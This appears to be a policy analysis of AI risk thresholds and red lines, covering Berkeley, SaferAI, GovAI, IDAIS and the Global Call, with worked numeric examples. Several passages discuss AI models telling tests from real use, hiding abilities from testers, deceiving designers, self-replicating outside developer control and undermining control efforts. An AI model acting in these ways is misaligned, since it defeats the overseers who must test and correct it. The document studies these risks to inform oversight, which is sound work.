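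Raman and colleagues base the real number of attempts on an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that someone might steal a pathogen with malicious intent once every 50 to 200 years. They note that other researchers heavily contested the assumptions behind it. If each theft counted as one attempt, a 25-point rise in the chance of success would add, on average, one successful attempt every 200 to 800 years.

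The limit is also the same for all four kinds of weapon, although a chemical attack might kill dozens of people and an engineered virus might kill millions. GovAI's researchers hoped to expose this kind of inconsistency by stating every risk in the same unit. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) agrees with GovAI and argues that misuse thresholds should start from expected harm and take into account how the developer releases the model.

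Applying the limit to each stage of an attack can also understate or overstate how much a model helps an attacker overall. Suppose an attack has four stages, and an attacker without the model has a 70% chance of getting through each one. The chance of completing all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A model that raises each stage's chance to 94% stays within the limit, since each rise is 24 points, but the chance of completing the attack is now 0.94⁴, or 78%. An evaluator who also estimated the whole attack would notice this. Conversely, if laboratory work has a 1% chance of success, a model that raises the chance of successful planning from 60% to 90% exceeds the limit but raises the chance of a completed attack only from 0.6% to 0.9%.

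To avoid both errors, evaluators would need to know how much a model helps at each stage and how the stages combine. For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists expert estimates of the uplift at each stage as a key missing input.

Whether a model exceeds the limit can also depend on the scoring method. Suppose novices score 40 on a test, experts score 70, and novices with the model score 56. The 16-point gain is within the limit for a rise in accuracy, but it exceeds the limit for progress towards expert level because it is more than 10 points and closes just over half the gap between novices and experts. A developer who could choose the method could therefore choose one that keeps its model within the limit. The best way to prevent this is to apply every scoring method that the data allow and count the model as over the limit if it fails any of them.

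### Whether "intolerable" means "stop"

Raman and colleagues write that intolerable risks "are absolute" and that no benefit could justify failing to take reasonable steps to avoid them. But they also write that crossing some thresholds should lead only to stronger risk management, not to an immediate halt to development or deployment.

These statements are compatible if the first is about outcomes and the second is about warning points set well short of them. An epidemic would be unacceptable whatever the benefits, but a model that crosses a cautious threshold has only made an epidemic more likely, so a response short of a halt could be enough. This is probably the intended meaning, and it fits the paper's advice to leave a margin of safety.

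The Berkeley researchers do not consistently distinguish "substantial" from "intolerable" risk, however. Under their weapons rule, a model that reaches the "substantial" level is an intolerable risk. But in a footnote on high-stakes uses such as healthcare, they call a substantial increase "critical" and place it distinctly below an intolerable one. If a model scored 30 points, the company could cite the footnote to argue that it had not reached the intolerable level, while critics could cite the weapons rule to argue that it had.

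The recommended responses differ by risk. For weapons, Raman and colleagues think strict capability thresholds could delay development or deployment if good tests exist. For deception, they would stop training larger versions of a model that could tell tests from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there was strong evidence that it was safe. For misinformation, they would mostly restrict where companies can use the model. Four months later, the same five researchers took a stricter position in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks, and they wrote that when a model approaches an intolerable-risk threshold, response plans "need to include saying no". The article doesn't specify which thresholds require a refusal and which only allow one.

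Raman and colleagues also say that they do not draw red lines for intolerable outcomes, and they describe their work as a template for developers and policymakers. But they have "high confidence" that no model should be allowed to cross the deception threshold, which would in effect make it a red line. The disclaimer makes more sense if it means that setting red lines is not their role, since they think companies should not set these limits alone and want regulators to decide what level of harm is acceptable. It can still cause confusion about where a threshold belongs. They write that self-replication could be a red line, with the threshold several levels before it, but their table puts the threshold at self-replication itself.

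### Whether a broad list helps

Raman and colleagues have a good case for setting thresholds for more than catastrophes. If companies promise to hold back a model only when it crosses an intolerable-risk threshold, the promise doesn't cover any harm without a threshold. People also disagree about what counts as severe. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poor one, so a list written by a few large companies is likely to leave out some harms.

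The added risks are not always harder to measure. For discrimination, Raman and colleagues mention comparing the rates at which different groups get a good outcome. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity. If a lender using the model approved 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the ratio would be 0.75 and an auditor would have reason to investigate. Auditors can calculate the ratio from ordinary lending records, which is far easier than running a biological uplift trial. Raman and colleagues warn that the ratio can mislead unless auditors also check people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

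The strongest objection is that a model's developer often cannot control these harms. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it gives good advice on pathogens. But the lending ratio depends on how a bank uses the model, and the bank may not yet be a customer when the developer decides whether to release it. The threshold for socioeconomic disruption depends on whether a country has a basic income or something similar, so the same model could be tolerable in one country and intolerable in another. GovAI's researchers would leave out job losses for this kind of reason.

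In the case study on misinformation, one of the added risks, Raman and colleagues decide against a direct limit on "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce by mistake, because these may be unavoidable and do little harm in some uses, such as writing fiction. They suggest measuring how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. About 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. An evaluator would combine this measure with estimates of how far a false answer might spread and how much harm it could do, then set a stricter limit for medical advice than for advice on house plants. A model too unreliable for diagnosis could still be sold for other purposes.

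This is a sensible way to regulate products, but it means judging each use separately, whereas the weapons rule applies to the whole model. Raman and colleagues also ask whether it is already too late to set a threshold for misinformation. Less than ten years ago, they write, they might have said yes. But people's tolerance seems to have grown as social media became part of daily life, which suggests that a society, like a company, can persuade itself that a risk has become acceptable.

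Calling all eight risks intolerable probably weakens the word. If a company may go on selling a model whose misinformation is "intolerable", it will be easier to argue for selling one that gives intolerable help with weapons. It would be better to keep the broad list but use two kinds of limit. Dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons would have thresholds that can stop a release, and harms such as discrimination would have limits on particular uses, enforced against both the developer and whoever deploys the model. Raman and colleagues already recommend different responses along these lines, so this would mostly change the labels.

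### The centre's later work on cyberattacks

The centre returned to one of the eight risks in January 2026 with *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. In it, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise companies for treating thresholds as strict yes-or-no points and for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Both criticisms also apply to the 2025 paper. Its 25-point rule is a yes-or-no point, and its thresholds for five of the eight risks use "substantial" or "substantially".

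In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against technology companies and government agencies. This looks like the change in attackers' methods described in one of the 2025 paper's cyber thresholds. But that threshold also requires the change to outpace the development of defences, and the paper gave no way to measure this. Jackson and colleagues revised the threshold to refer to how easily defenders can stop an attack and recover from it, and added a separate condition for any rapid or dramatic shift in the threat. They concede that the new version keeps some of the faults they find in other people's thresholds.

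They mainly propose supporting such thresholds with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables where each variable's probability depends on the variables that feed into it. When new evidence changes one probability, the software recalculates the rest. For phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files), the variables might include how convincing the AI's writing is, how well filters work, and whether an employee opens the email.

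A small calculation with figures from their review shows why the links are important. In one experiment, 12% of people clicked on a link in ordinary phishing emails and 54% clicked when AI had written them. The same researchers found that an AI model could detect about 97% of phishing emails. Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 emails and an ordinary filter blocks 80% of them, which is an invented figure:

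| Emails sent | Who writes them | Filter | People who click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Criminal | Ordinary | 24 |
| 1,000 | AI | Ordinary | 108 |
| 1,000 | AI | AI | 15 |
| 4,000 | AI | AI | About 60 |

AI raises the click rate by 42 points, far more than the 25-point increase that would be intolerable for weapons. With a good enough filter, fewer people click than before, but if AI also lets the criminal send four times as many emails, the total number of clicks rises again. The last row is plausible because recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, though AI may not have caused the increase. A capability threshold would treat the last three rows alike.

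Jackson and colleagues built only small illustrative networks and did not propose a definitive threshold. They found plenty of information on phishing, but no standard method for turning AI test results into the probabilities a network needs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does propose a minimum threshold for cyber risk, but acknowledges important uncertainties in the numbers behind it.

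## SaferAI's route from a numeric risk tolerance to measurable indicators

The Berkeley researchers recommended adding a risk tolerance to their thresholds but left the numbers blank. SaferAI's framework, published the same month, starts with that number. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want each developer to commit to a maximum level of risk and derive everything else from it, including how good its safeguards have to be. The figure is binding, unlike in GovAI's method, and a developer that cannot achieve the required safeguards must pause development.

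### From a tolerance to required safeguards

The tolerance is a probability of a given harm over a given period, such as an X% chance per year of $Y million in damage. Where severity is hard to express in dollars, Campos and colleagues accept a description of the harmful event, as long as the probability is still a number. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This would be a very loose limit in practice, because a 10% chance each year gives a 65% chance of at least one such attack over ten years.

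Next, the developer builds a risk model, as in GovAI's method. For example, the developer might ask experts which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by 10 percentage points. The developer could then interpret scores on a test made up of such tasks in terms of real-world risk.

Those scores are one kind of "key risk indicator", a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is. The developer pairs each level of a risk indicator with a minimum level of a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. Some control indicators concern theft of the model, and others concern misuse. One misuse indicator is the number of conversations a month in which users get around the model's restrictions. For models that are clearly capable of serious harm, Campos and colleagues also want positive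 evidence that the model won't cause it. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet shown a method that gives strong assurance of this for large language models.

In the paper's worked example, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, must maintain security level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. The aim is to keep the chance of causing more than $500 million of economic damage below 1% a year. (The paper says "below $500M", presumably a slip for "above".) Campos and colleagues call the example fictional, so it only shows what such a rule would look like. A real rule would also need a control indicator for misuse, because level 3 security should stop a criminal gang from stealing the model but does nothing about a paying customer who tricks the model into helping with an attack.

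The tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. Here is how that could work for a 1% tolerance, with invented figures:

| Cybench score | Yearly chance of $500 million in damage without safeguards | Share of attackers the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | None |
| 60% | 5% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 95% |

If the best available safeguards stop 90% of attackers, the developer can build the model that scores 60% but not the one that scores 80%. Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in this position. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer can control the risk mainly by limiting what the model can do.

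SaferAI wants developers to do most of this work before the final training run, since strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure grows as a release approaches. Developers can use the fairly regular relationship between computing power and performance to predict which indicator levels a model will reach. During training, they would have to measure the indicators and look for unforeseen dangers.

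### The tolerance behind a capability threshold

Any rule that requires specific safeguards at a given capability leaves some risk, and a company that adopts the rule accepts that risk even if it never calculates it. Campos and colleagues therefore say that developers already set a risk tolerance through their choice of safeguards, but in a form that most outsiders cannot interpret. In the invented example, a company that required its safeguards to stop only half of attackers at a score of 60% would accept a 2.5% yearly chance of $500 million in damage. Nobody could work this out from the rule alone, because the calculation also requires the risk without safeguards.

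A capability threshold implies a particular risk tolerance only when combined with a risk model. A company without a risk model has accepted an unknown amount of risk, which is arguably worse than accepting an amount it knows is high.

Stating the tolerance is useful mainly because it shows how the other limits should change. Suppose the number of attackers doubles, and the unsafeguarded risk at a score of 60% rises from 5% to about 10%. A company committed to 1% now needs safeguards that stop 90% of attackers instead of 80%. A company that has published only a capability threshold can leave its rule unchanged, so the risk it accepts doubles without anyone deciding to accept more. Campos and colleagues are especially worried about this kind of unplanned increase because safeguards may become less adequate as capabilities increase.

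SaferAI also describes the tolerance as a budget. A developer that wants its model to be good at coding could use more of the budget on the risk of cyberattacks and less on other risks. However, SaferAI defines the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, and its worked example applies to a single developer. If ten developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing the damage, the chance that at least one would cause it is nearly 10%. Someone would have to divide the budget among companies as well as risks.

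### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI has since tried to build the risk models that its framework needs. It began with a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which linked one test of AI capability to one step of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then modelled nine complete types of attack, from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state stealing missile designs. Each model has the same basic form:

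expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

SaferAI broke the chance of a successful attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, all of which must succeed. It estimated each number for attacks without AI, mostly from historical data, then asked how that number would change if attackers had a model that could complete tasks up to a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

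Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine types, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and revise them, which took weeks or months. For the other eight types, the researchers prompted the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with descriptions of five invented experts and had it produce the estimates. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

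With the AI available in October 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models but fell in those for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that part of the apparent fall came from Claude's uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original ones and so left out some of the rare, very expensive attacks that had raised the average.

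Human experts and Claude both provided estimates for the ransomware model for smaller businesses, so their answers can be compared directly. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, if the numbers for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the total would be 0.3³ = 0.027 of the human figure, or about 37 times lower. The actual estimates of the increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

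The human estimates were also very uncertain. The mean of their combined distribution was above its 75th percentile, so a small chance of enormous losses accounted for much of the expected damage. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists four checks on the simulated experts. The researchers tested whether the AI could predict how long human teams took to solve the Cybench tasks, whether its estimates rose with task difficulty, whether they moved in the right direction when attackers or defences got stronger, and whether their trends resembled those of human experts. Only the solving times have a known right answer, and they measure task difficulty rather than the damage an attacker could do. Jackson and colleagues report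 that participants at their workshop were encouraged by studies in which simulated and human estimates correlated closely. But estimates can correlate perfectly and still all be ten times too low, which would be a serious problem when comparing them with a fixed tolerance.

GovAI published a separate expert study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, about malicious programs that spread by themselves. If AI gained the relevant capability, the experts' median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. They disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so their answers would not have been enough to set a control indicator.

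### Numbers proposed for catastrophe

SaferAI has not proposed a tolerance for human extinction, but Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, has suggested one. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, the acceptable chance of extinction has to be 10 to 100 times lower, between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

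The result depends heavily on the starting point. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a LessWrong post by SaferAI's researchers, gives the US regulator's benchmark for reactor core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. That is 1,000 times looser than Russell's figure, though it also covers accidents less serious than a full meltdown. From this benchmark, Russell's method would give an extinction limit of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The Dutch nuclear formula, which sets much stricter limits for larger disasters, would give about 1 in 6 × 10²² for eight billion deaths. Regulators designed these rules for power plant accidents, and there is little reason to think any of them makes sense for human extinction.

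Russell added that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. This implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly equal to a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century. In the same article, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts it at 25%. Neither man has called his estimate an acceptable level of risk. But by SaferAI's reasoning, a chief executive who gives such an estimate and carries on developing AI shows that he tolerates a risk of that size. He could reply that his own company adds little to a danger that its competitors would create anyway.

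A limit of 1 in 100 million is also far too small for anyone to check with current methods. Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. Setting separate levels seems more practical because less extreme harms such as cyberattacks happen often enough to provide some data.

### Whether an estimate can show that a tolerance has been met

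Suppose the tolerance is 1% a year and the risk estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. A developer would need a central estimate of 0.1% or less to show that the risk is within the tolerance, because the true risk could be ten times higher. A regulator would need a central estimate above 10% to show that the risk exceeds the tolerance. If the estimate falls between 0.1% and 10%, neither can show whether the risk is within the tolerance.

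A developer could deal with this by leaving a tenfold margin of safety, but that would not fix other limitations of SaferAI's cyber models. The models calculate average damage, whereas the worked example limits the chance of a very large loss. A guaranteed loss of $5 million every year has the same average as a 1% annual chance of losing $500 million, but only the second would put the developer at its limit. Murray and colleagues say that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss, and that rare extreme losses probably need separate models.

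The cyber models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues made this assumption because people could still bypass the safeguards on leading AI models, and they say that a later version could include the probability of getting access. Without that probability, the cyber models can link capability to harm but can't be used to work out how strong a developer's safeguards must be, a step that SaferAI added to GovAI's method. Developers could also have little time to strengthen their safeguards. Leading AI models scored about 20% on Cybench when SaferAI published its framework, and 55% to 60% by October 2025. A developer that had adopted the fictional 60% rule would have had about eight months to reach security level 3.

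SaferAI's researchers largely accept these criticisms. Campos and colleagues wrote that current methods cannot rigorously show that a given level of safeguards keeps risk below the tolerance. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, though they think the models can help with comparisons, such as deciding which step of an attack to defend first.

SaferAI defends publishing uncertain numbers by pointing to nuclear power. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected the findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with such events. Writing down the assumptions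 also let others correct them.

Fabien, a commenter on the LessWrong post, doubted that the comparison holds for cyberattacks. He expected better results from asking experts directly how much damage a new AI model would do. He argued that SaferAI's approach leaves out how attacks multiply when they are profitable and how defenders spend more when they are losing money. He also argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, SaferAI's model only obscures their disagreement.

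Krys, one of the researchers who built the cyber models, replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a broad question may lead each of them to imagine a different attack. Splitting up the estimate also shows where the risk comes from. But SaferAI's researchers agreed that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they treat the behaviour of attackers and defenders as fixed, and said they had not had the time or money to compare the two methods. They would like to use both, checking the detailed models against the experts' overall estimates. Krys said SaferAI is working on a more qualitative approach for loss of control.

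The nuclear example is a good argument for building and publishing risk models, but a weaker one for relying on them to approve a release. For now, regulators could reasonably hold that a developer should stop if even the low end of a risk estimate is above the tolerance, but that an estimate below the tolerance does not prove the AI model is safe.

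## Red lines proposed by scientists and campaign groups

Supporters of red lines name things that no AI system should do, or be able to do, and ask governments to prohibit them. This approach avoids the risk estimates that SaferAI's framework depends on. A group of Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines in Beijing in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit. Campaign groups took the idea to the United Nations in 2025. A year later, some of the same groups asked governments to start by prohibiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI and each generation speeds up the next.

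A red line can limit a system's behaviour (what it does), its capabilities (what it could do) or its use (what people do with it). Inspectors would need different evidence for each. They can test for a capability before release, but they can detect behaviour only when it happens, and they have to monitor customers as well as the developer to enforce limits on use.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

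The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings that the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started in October 2023. At the second meeting, in Beijing, 24 experts signed a joint statement, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a company that signed the Seoul commitments two months later.

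IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five red lines:

- Replication and self-improvement: a system must not be capable of copying or upgrading itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
- Power seeking: no AI system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- Weapons: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
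- Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross the other four lines.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit capability, while the line on power seeking limits behaviour. The weapons line is close to an uplift threshold and, like the Berkeley paper, leaves "substantially" undefined. None of the five lines limits how people use AI, so the cyberattack line doesn't cover a criminal who directs an attack and uses AI to help. That gap looks more serious since the fifth dialogue, in London. Scientists there warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua University's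 *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Small changes in wording can also change what a red line prohibits. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the Beijing statement as a ban on developing systems that "can" seek power. A model that could seek power but never did would comply with the statement but violate the summary. The summary's wording would probably prohibit far more models, since most capable ones could take some action to gain influence.

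The statement's version is hard to apply too. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) suggested that AI might already have crossed some of the lines, citing Microsoft's Copilot, which had said that people should worship it. The example is weak, but the statement gives no basis for rejecting it, because the signatories didn't define "unduly" or explain whether talk counts as action.

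The Beijing signatories proposed that developers be required to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, and that governments register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. They also wanted researchers to turn the red lines into workable tests before any system posed a meaningful risk of crossing them.

Six months later, participants in the Venice dialogue concentrated on enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability suggesting that a model may cross a red line or come close to one. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured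 argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and states could require outside experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment.

The Venice signatories wanted the safety case to be a quantitative analysis that "would convince the scientific community". This is a very high standard, given that SaferAI's researchers say current methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep risk below a chosen level. A regulator would have to either stop every model above the early-warning thresholds or accept a weaker argument than the signatories asked for. The choice of thresholds would therefore matter a great deal, but the signatories did not suggest any levels.

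The signatories also called for research into verification, so that governments could check a developer's test results and confirm that the promised safeguards were in place. Later methods might let states check each other's claims, including declarations of large training runs. The signatories mentioned audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

At the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the scientists wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at control. Earlier IDAIS statements had described such risks as largely in the future, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). The Shanghai signatories wanted governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring both before and after release. They also called for global, verifiable red lines on actions that AI must never take, with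 an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

Concordia AI describes the Shanghai red lines as "behavioral", whereas most of the Beijing lines concern capability. A limit on behaviour lets people go on using a capable model as long as it behaves well, but no amount of testing can prove that the model will never break the limit.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Its organisers announced it in *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the campaign. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, was another organiser.

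By mid-2026, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had more than 300 prominent signatories and the support of over 90 organisations. The signatories included 15 winners of Nobel Prizes or the Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and Ahmet Üzümcü, former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer also signed, but neither company did. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed as a company.

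The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, which gave them about 15 months, and to make sure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers' own list of next steps is less ambitious. They suggest that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly could begin work on a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could start talks on a treaty. Neither step would itself establish an operational red line. In late September 2026, campaigners were still asking governments to open negotiations.

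The organisers give ten examples of possible red lines, six on uses of AI and four on its behaviours. They define behaviours as what AI systems "can do", however, which is really capability. Here are most of the examples, sorted by what each one limits and set beside the Beijing lines:

| What the line limits | Beijing statement | Global Call's examples | What an inspector would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
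| Behaviour | Seeking undue power | Posing as a human without disclosing that it is AI | Records of what the system did |
| Capability | Copying or improving itself; damaging cyberattacks; deceiving designers or regulators; substantial help with weapons design | Copying or significantly improving itself; disrupting critical infrastructure; helping to develop weapons of mass destruction; continuing to run after people lose control and try to stop it | The model, in controlled tests |
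| Use | None | Control of nuclear launches; killing without meaningful human control; social scoring and mass surveillance | The government or company using the system |

One of the organisers' examples, a ban on deploying systems that are both more persuasive than human experts and used to manipulate large populations, doesn't fit any single row. An inspector would need to test the model to prove the first condition and would need evidence about its users to prove the second.

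Governments have found it easiest to agree on limits to how AI is used. The organisers note that the US and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and that all 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. But the recommendation isn't binding, and neither country can easily inspect the other's launch systems. These limits also do little to settle when a company should stop developing or deploying a model, because the same general-purpose model could help a school or a secret police force.

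The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but several of their examples have conditions. They would prohibit systems from copying themselves without human authorisation, and would prohibit the "uncontrolled" release of cyberattack agents. These conditions are reasonable, because researchers sometimes need to copy models or test attacks. But the strictness of each prohibition then depends on how "authorisation" or "uncontrolled" is defined.

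### The 2026 statement on recursive self-improvement

CeSIA and The Future Society returned to the United Nations on 24 September 2026 with AI Safety Connect, a group that holds events on AI safety. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They argue that governments should use those limits to establish one common threshold that independent bodies can verify. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed.

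The signatories also want an independent authority that can require developers to demonstrate the safety of their most capable systems, including those used only inside the company. Covering internal systems is especially important for recursive self-improvement, because a company could use a model to build its successor for months before releasing either one, and a check at release would come too late. Auditors would decide what to test and could publish their findings, and governments would prepare shutdown mechanisms for a crisis.

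This proposal closes a large gap in the Global Call, whose example covers only systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". If a company's directors approved a fully automated research programme, a system that could not go beyond what they had approved would not cross that line. The Beijing line is stricter, because it requires human assistance as well as approval. The 2026 signatories want to limit recursive self-improvement even where a company has authorised it. Campaigners now worry mainly about companies that pursue it deliberately, as in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026).

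The proposed limit is best understood as a limit on use, since it concerns how companies use AI in their own research. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, also refers to limiting "use" in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). In practice, the threshold might still be defined by capability, because most company limits are. The limit would also be temporary, applying only "until it can be done safely". This is closer to Seoul's "unless adequately mitigated" than to a permanent ban, although an independent authority, rather than the company, would judge what was safe.

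The signatories do not give a level for the threshold or a unit for measuring it. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, addresses part of this problem by asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement. Suppose governments allowed AI to do no more than half of a company's research. A company where AI wrote 95% of the code but people chose every experiment would exceed the limit if research were measured by code, but not if it were measured by decisions.

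### Making one red line testable

An inspector would need to know what counts as a copy before checking the line against autonomous replication, even though the line looks like one of the easiest to check because a second copy of the model is either running or not. AI agents can start further instances of the same model on the developer's own computers to divide up a task, and the developer can stop all of them. The danger comes from copies running on computers outside the developer's control, so a sensible rule would probably count only those.

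A red line on self-replication also needs a defined test environment. If testers give a model its own weights and an empty server, it only has to copy some files and start a program. In a harder test, the model would have to steal its weights from a secure network, find money, rent a server and avoid detection. The harder test is more realistic, but the result depends on the company's security as well as the model's ability, so the same model could cross the line at one company and not at another. Regulators would have to choose a standard network for every test, and seal it off so that a successful copy couldn't escape.

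The rule also needs to define how much human help is allowed. A tester who tells the model to copy itself has arguably given it "explicit human approval", in which case the test can't show that the model would copy itself without approval. The usual solution would be to treat the instruction as a stand-in for a decision the model might make by itself, and measure only whether the model could carry it out. Testers would still need rules about hints, tools and repeated attempts.

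Help with a single step can change the result completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that replication has five stages. The model gets through four of them 90% of the time each, but the fifth, an identity check for renting a server, only 10% of the time. Alone, it succeeds in 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%, of its attempts. If a tester completes the identity check, it succeeds in 0.9⁴, or about 66%. An easier test, in which the testers supply the weights and the server, might give 95%:

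| Test | Success rate | Over a 50% limit? | Over a 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers supply the weights and a server | 95% | Yes | Yes |
| Testers complete the identity check | 66% | Yes | Yes |
| Model does everything | 7% | No | Yes |

The last two columns show why the rule has to specify a success rate. A 50% limit would be too high for an event that only has to happen once. If a model succeeds in 1 attempt in 1,000, and its copies make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

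Showing that a model is below a low limit takes a lot of testing. If a model fails all 20 of its attempts, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 attempts with no successes. That is expensive if each attempt takes days, but far more practical than recruiting thousands of volunteers for an uplift trial, because testers can run many copies of a model at once.

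A testable version of the line might therefore say that a model told to replicate, with a standard set of tools and no further help, must not get a working copy running outside a standard test network in any of 300 attempts. Every number in this rule is open to dispute, but two inspectors could apply it and expect to reach similar verdicts.

If the model can hide its abilities, 300 failures prove very little. The Beijing scientists anticipated this with their red line on deception, but compliance with it is even harder to test, because a model that consistently deceives its testers will also appear to pass a test for deception. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as records of the model's training or studies of its internal workings.

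### Leaving the details to negotiation

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* deliberately avoids this kind of detail. It "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and says the definitions must come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". Its organisers think rival states can agree on red lines because all of them want to avoid disasters that cross borders. They also want experts in each field to develop the concrete proposals. In March 2026, for example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began a list of ways that people might misuse AI in its field.

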